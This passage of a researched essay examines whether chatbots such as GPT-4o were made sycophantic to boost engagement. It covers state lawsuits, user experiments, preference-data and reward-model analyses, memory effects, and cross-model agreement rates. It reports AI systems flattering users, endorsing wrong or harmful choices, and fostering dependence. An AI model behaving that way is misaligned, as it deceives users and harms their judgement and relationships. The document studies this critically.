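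This is also the weak point in OpenAI's August statement. OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". HH had done well on that measure. OpenAI rejected the endless feed that Goedecke feared, but not the kind of evidence that had helped HH win. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details.

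People can return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI had some reason to worry about dependence. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but anyone measuring satisfaction by daily returns would still count them as satisfied.

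### What the states allege

In December 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general (2025) warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies that they could be liable for "employing dark patterns", including sycophancy. The letter cites DarkBench, but it also says that giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Like Goedecke, the attorneys general thought something could be a dark pattern even if it arose by accident.

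Lawsuits since then have alleged that the sycophancy was deliberate. Tech Justice Law is an advocacy group that brings cases for people who say chatbots harmed them. Its *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a woman who killed herself, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic in order to keep users "hooked and engaged". Its *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a man who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, alleges both that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be addictive and sycophantic and that the harm followed from a decision to cut safety testing short. The public record supports the claim that OpenAI failed to test for sycophancy far better than the claim that it designed the chatbot to be addictive.

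Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that the company engineered ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations yield more data and make purchases more likely. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly over claims about safety that they say were unfounded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. At least four of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. The eight states' suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations.

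These are allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as replying that "no system can be perfect" and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will add more. In that reply, OpenAI defends its safeguards but does not address the claim that the agreeableness was there to keep people engaged.

Better evidence may come from a separate investigation. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Records of the decision to release HH would be the most useful, because they might show whether the people who approved it connected the rise in users returning daily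 with the flattery their colleagues had complained about.

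## Do users reward flattery, and does their approval produce it?

OpenAI's internal records are private, so the best available evidence on whether people reward flattery comes from experiments in which they talk to a flattering chatbot and then say what they thought of it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the figures for the three sets of prompts were 48, 51 and 47. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

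They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that took their side or the other side. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering chatbot again for similar questions. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot also left people 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

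The results also support the unstated step in Goedecke's argument, that flattery is a trick because users mistake it for an assessment. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often whichever chatbot they had used.

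But the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the other one criticized them. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. That is a fair reason for leaving out a neutral condition, but it doesn't remove the problem. They also write that sycophancy "drives engagement", although they measured people's intentions, not their behavior.

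### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, added the neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). Because GPT-4o tends to flatter even without instructions to do so, they ran the neutral chatbot's answers through the model again to remove approving language.

The researchers ran five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks about subjects where careless encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

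At the end, people in the flattering group still slightly preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both effects are small (d = 0.19 and d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The time people spent with others did not change.

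In another of the studies, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6 per cent of the choices, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. This is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' result that people like flattery, because participants could have chosen a neutral chatbot and most did not. Those who chose the flattering one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

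Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a single flattering conversation with a neutral one. The flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the harm measured in the earlier experiments came from comparing flattery with criticism.

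This only partly supports Goedecke's prediction that disappointed users would retreat to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small shift towards it, but users did not have to fail at anything first. The chatbot came to feel almost as understanding as the people in participants' lives, and this narrowing gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the drop in social satisfaction. That resembles one part of Goedecke's story, the partner who never seems as understanding as the chatbot. But people did not withdraw from others, and the study did not track what happened to those who acted on bad encouragement and regretted it.

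The study also could not show whether flattery makes people talk to a chatbot more, because the researchers fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend. Participants could still drop out, and did so at similar rates in all three chatbot groups, but the bonus for finishing may have mattered more to them than the chatbot's manner.

### What people vote for

If people like flattery, that preference should show up in the comparisons that companies use for training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They did the work at Meta, which develops chatbots, and three of them had helped create one of the datasets, Community Alignment.

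The other two were HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer, and Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from users of a public ranking site. A Gemini model scored how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The researchers then compared the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
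|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In Chatbot Arena, the two answers differed in agreeableness in 48.2 per cent of comparisons. The more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of these (28.4 out of 48.2).

This would tempt a company that wanted a higher rank. Suppose its model is exactly as good as a rival's, and the company makes it the more agreeable of the two whenever their answers differ in agreeableness. If agreeableness caused the wins, then of every 100 votes the model would get 28.4 from those comparisons and half of the remaining 51.8, or about 54 votes instead of 50. That difference could matter among closely matched models.

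But the figures do not show that agreeableness caused the wins. The two answers usually come from different models, and the better model may write answers that are both more agreeable and more useful. Users are also often right, and then the agreeable answer is the correct one. The Arena margin for valid factual claims was 14.2 points.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the Arena margin shrank to 2.0 points. Voters had a stronger dislike of the opposite mistake, wrongly pushing back against a valid claim. Only the rejected answer did this in 6.3 per cent of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2 per cent. Some of what looks like a taste for flattery may therefore be annoyance at being wrongly corrected. A cleaner test would have one model write two versions of each answer that differed only in how much they agreed with the user.

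The best evidence for Goedecke comes from Arena votes on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the margin for the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points. These voters seemed to reward being told they were right when they weren't. However, this group is only known to contain more than 100 comparisons, and if it is barely larger than that, the margin could be off by about 13 points in either direction. For the same kind of claim, the margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and people in Community Alignment leaned slightly towards the less agreeable answer. Arena users who made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism also leaned towards the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points.

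### From votes to a flattering model

The formula for RLHF gives a rough idea of what would happen if a model were trained on these votes, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not do. A 59 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points in a reward model's score. If flattering answers have this lead, training the invented model that starts out flattering in 20 per cent of its answers raises that share to about 26 per cent when β, the strength of training, is 1, and to about 34 per cent when β is 2. So a weak preference can have a noticeable effect if the training is strong. These figures probably overstate the effect, since much of the agreement that voters liked was not flattery.

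Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models. For each of a large set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers per prompt increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on those where correcting answers had.

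Training on human approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't always. The result depends more on what people approve of on a particular subject than on whether a company trains on approval. OpenAI's reward models are private, so nobody outside the company can check how often they score agreement higher.

Flattery can also arise without users' clicks or votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using another AI system as the judge, with written instructions to reward qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. A model wrote those instructions, and one set included an instruction to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 40 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked 20 qualities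 likely to have this effect, and qualities picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a company that was only trying to make its chatbot kind could make it more sycophantic this way.

### Two ways that memory can lead to flattery

Memory can increase flattery without changing a model's training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with something they shouldn't, each written for an invented person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

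The effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured can occur without an offended user or a decision by the company, and it should disappear when a user turns memory off. Parakhin described a different mechanism, in which memory led to flattery through users' complaints and further training.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the invented people had tidy profiles and the messages played on those profiles. But MIT researchers used two weeks of conversations from people's daily lives and found that this context also made four of five models more agreeable. A company that adds memory to make its chatbot more useful may therefore unintentionally make it more flattering.

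### Why some models flatter less

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, flatter users too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including seven open-weight ones from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and found sycophancy throughout the group. In a more direct comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B agreed inappropriately about as often as GPT-4o. If companies trained chatbots to flatter only to keep customers talking, we would expect less flattery from models whose makers gain nothing from a long conversation.

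| Model | Company | Inappropriate agreement, no profile | With a matching profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Anthropic | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 21% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 28% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 29% | 43% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 48% | 50% |

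The most likely reason is that companies use similar training methods, and often similar data, whatever their business. This counts against the idea that flattery exists to hold people's attention. It doesn't rule out commercial motives more broadly, because the makers of open-weight models also want people to adopt their models and may want to do well in public rankings.

Goedecke predicted less flattery from Anthropic and Google. On this test, the prediction held for Anthropic but not for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate.

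Shared methods can't be the whole explanation either, because rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent. That range suggests that companies can greatly reduce this kind of flattery if they try. OpenAI's rate for GPT-5.2 was about a fifth of its rate for GPT-4o, so commercial pressure doesn't make flattery unavoidable.

The test measures failure to challenge doubtful claims, so a model could have a low rate and still flatter people by praising mediocre work too warmly. Goedecke wrote in 2026 that he did not know whether the newest models were less sycophantic in general or only towards the people who had loved GPT-4o. The grader counts hints of approval and convenient omissions as well as open agreement, but it might accept the feeble objections that he suspects models of using on experts.

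### Whether flattery lengthens real use

No published study appears to have measured whether flattery makes people spend more time with a chatbot. The experiments either recorded what people said they would do or set the amount of use in advance. OpenAI's test of the HH version came closest, but it could not separate the effect of flattery from that of the update's other changes.

The nearest public evidence on the length of real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Conversations tended to go on substantially longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. The logs are even weaker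 evidence about flattery itself, because more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, leaving few conversations without it for comparison. The sample also includes only people who reported harm, many of them recruited through a support group.

A company could settle the question by randomly giving users one of two versions of a chatbot that differed only in how readily they flattered. It would need to record for several months how often people returned, how long they stayed and how many cancelled their subscriptions. If it also asked them how the chatbot's advice had turned out, it could see whether disappointed users come back or leave. OpenAI runs A/B tests, so it could conduct such a trial.
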